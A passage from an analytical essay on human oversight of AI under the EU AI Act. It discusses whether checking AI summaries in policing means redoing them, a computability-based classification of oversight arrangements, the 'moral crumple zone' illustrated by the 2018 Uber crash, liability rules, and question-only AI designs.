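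Sterz and colleagues, whom Chiodo and colleagues cite, have since listed what an overseer needs: an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on one's own judgment, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The AI Act covers the first two fairly well. It does less for an overseer who is exhausted or afraid of annoying a manager, although Article 26's requirement of "support" might help.

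### Whether checking an analysis means redoing it

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that some oversight rules are impossible to follow. They examine police use of general-purpose AI, meaning language models that can be asked to do almost any task. A narrow tool, such as a face matcher, gives a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that the tool lacks. But when a language model summarises witness statements, it does the officer's own analysis. They argue that to find a mistake, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, so the AI saves no work. They conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time savings and meaningful oversight.

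This is not true of every task. A certificate, for example, lets someone check an answer without repeating the search that found it. An experienced analyst may also have the skill to do a task but not the time, and still spot in minutes a mistake in work that would have taken them days.

Police summaries fall in between. Suppose an officer would need ten hours to read 500 pages of statements. An AI writes a summary with 40 factual claims, each with a page reference, and the officer spends three minutes checking each claim. This takes two hours and should catch invented or misquoted facts, but it will not reveal an important statement the AI left out. If that statement is on a single page, reading 50 pages at random gives the officer a 10% chance of finding it. The officer would have to read everything to be certain of finding it.

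Relins and Birks are therefore right about omissions but overstate the difficulty of catching false claims. A police force could also have officers redo one summary in 20 from the original statements. This would take about 5% of the original reading time and show roughly how often the AI leaves out something important, but it would not correct the other 19.

They anticipate part of this reply by citing a 2025 study by Rein, in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often unfit for use. This shows that an easy check can miss problems, but not that it is useless.

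Their warning about fluent writing is more troubling for officers who skim. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Officers who judge a summary by how well it reads could easily be misled, so they have good reason to check it against the original pages.

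### Sorting arrangements by how much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues think the law treats very different oversight arrangements alike. They classify these arrangements using computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause to query an outside source, called the oracle. Here the person is the oracle and the AI queries the person, the reverse of how AI safety writers use the word.

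A question counts as "real" only if the person's answer can change the result. The power to stop the machine does not count. This gives three types of arrangement:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
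- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. It might give the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient. Or the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling", answer questions about timing and luggage, and get a suggestion to take the train.

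An operator who can only press "accept" is doing trivial monitoring. One who picks a plan from GridOptions' table is taking an endpoint action. One who asks for a version that avoids the repair crew's line, and then for another that protects the hospital, is having an involved interaction. A question-only AI could therefore belong to any of the three types.

Some problems can be solved by consulting an oracle repeatedly but not by asking it once at the end. Chiodo and colleagues infer that a person of fixed ability can help with more problems if the machine consults them along the way. This is plausible, since an operator who cannot choose between complete plans may still know which hospital needs two supplies. They acknowledge that people are not abstract oracles. In theory, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing from 2^20 (about a million) options, but no one can read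 a list that long.

The classification measures an operator's influence rather than their understanding. Under it, an operator who picks one of 20 plans at random has taken an endpoint action, while one who refuses a dangerous plan for a good reason has only done trivial monitoring.

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between responsibility and explainability is unavoidable. If a person only approves the machine's result, it is easy to see who did what, but the person may understand very little of how the machine reached that result. If the person and machine respond to each other many times, the person has more influence, but investigators may be unable to trace a failure to either.

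They argue for this trade-off but do not prove it, and it is probably only a general tendency. If an operator asks for the hospital to keep two supplies, comparing the plans from before and after the request shows what it changed. Investigators with good logs could also rerun the software with one answer altered. This is harder for a long exchange, because a different early answer would also have changed what the person asked later.

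### Blame without control

Someone who approves a result is easy to identify and therefore easy to blame. Chiodo and colleagues cite Elish's 2019 term for such a person, the "moral crumple zone". The person protects the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while driving itself. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise people crossing the road away from a crossing. It spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her and warned the employee at the wheel only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a person's reaction time. The employee faced all the criminal liability, although crash investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture.

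The employee blamed in this case had some control over the outcome. They were looking down, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian and braked. The grid operator's position is worse in this respect, because they could give a plan their full attention and still have no way of knowing it was bad.

Some rules encourage companies to put a person in this position. According to Wilson and colleagues, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that one did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion column that gives no measurements, McClune (2026) argues that AI systems penalise the person whom the AI Act expects to override them, and that a user who corrects a model may have to start over. The operator's employer may also have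 little reason to welcome refusals, because refusing a plan might cost €200,000 that evening and nobody would ever know that it had prevented a blackout.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could divide liability for AI failures as they once did for asbestos. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, often could not show which employer had exposed them to the fibre that caused it. In 2006, the UK's highest court made each employer pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament changed this for mesothelioma the same year, making each employer liable for the full amount. Either approach would spare an injured person from proving who caused an AI failure. But to divide the damages, a court would have to estimate how much the developer, the company and the operator had each added to the risk, which is much harder than counting years of employment.

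### Comparing the remedies

Green would require a government agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before adopting an algorithm. Relins and Birks go further and want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until such evidence exists and an independent regulator decides it is sufficient.

This directly tests the assumption that Green criticises, but it takes a lot of work because a precise result requires many planted errors. The agency would also have to repeat the test when the AI changed because, as Relins and Birks note, approval of one version gives no information about the next. A comprehension audit could supplement the test but not replace it.

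Limits on use have an advantage because they don't depend on anyone's ability to review. Relins and Birks recommend a narrow tool wherever one can do the job. They also explain that it is hard to restrict only "high-stakes" uses, because a summary of an incident can seem harmless until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. They therefore propose treating all of policing as high-stakes. That seems too broad for tasks where checking is easy, such as finding a quotation in a long document.

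Legal duties on developers bind the people who have the information that the lender in the SCHUFA case lacked. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction. They also want companies to match their expectations of overseers to what overseers can do. However, the deployer, not the developer, decides whether an operator has six minutes or an hour, and whether a manager punishes refusals.

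Better design may not be enough for an operator who cannot evaluate the output. A test with planted errors would at least expose the problem, and the company would then have to check the plans another way or stop using the AI for that task.

### Whether any rule requires a question-only AI

None of these laws requires an AI to act only when someone asks it a question. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, comes closest. It recommends that, where appropriate, high-risk systems respond to the human operator and have built-in constraints they cannot override. A ban on unrequested action would be one such constraint, but other kinds would also qualify, such as a speed limit on a robot.

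The Act does not exempt systems that only answer questions either. Article 14 mentions automation bias as a particular concern for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as an oracle does. Similarly, SCHUFA supplied a score and left the action to others, but the Court of Justice did not accept that this kept its scoring outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

A question-only design would make parts of Article 14 easier to meet, because people can disregard an answer or shut the system down before anything happens. This would be harder with agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The design would not help with the duty to interpret outputs correctly.
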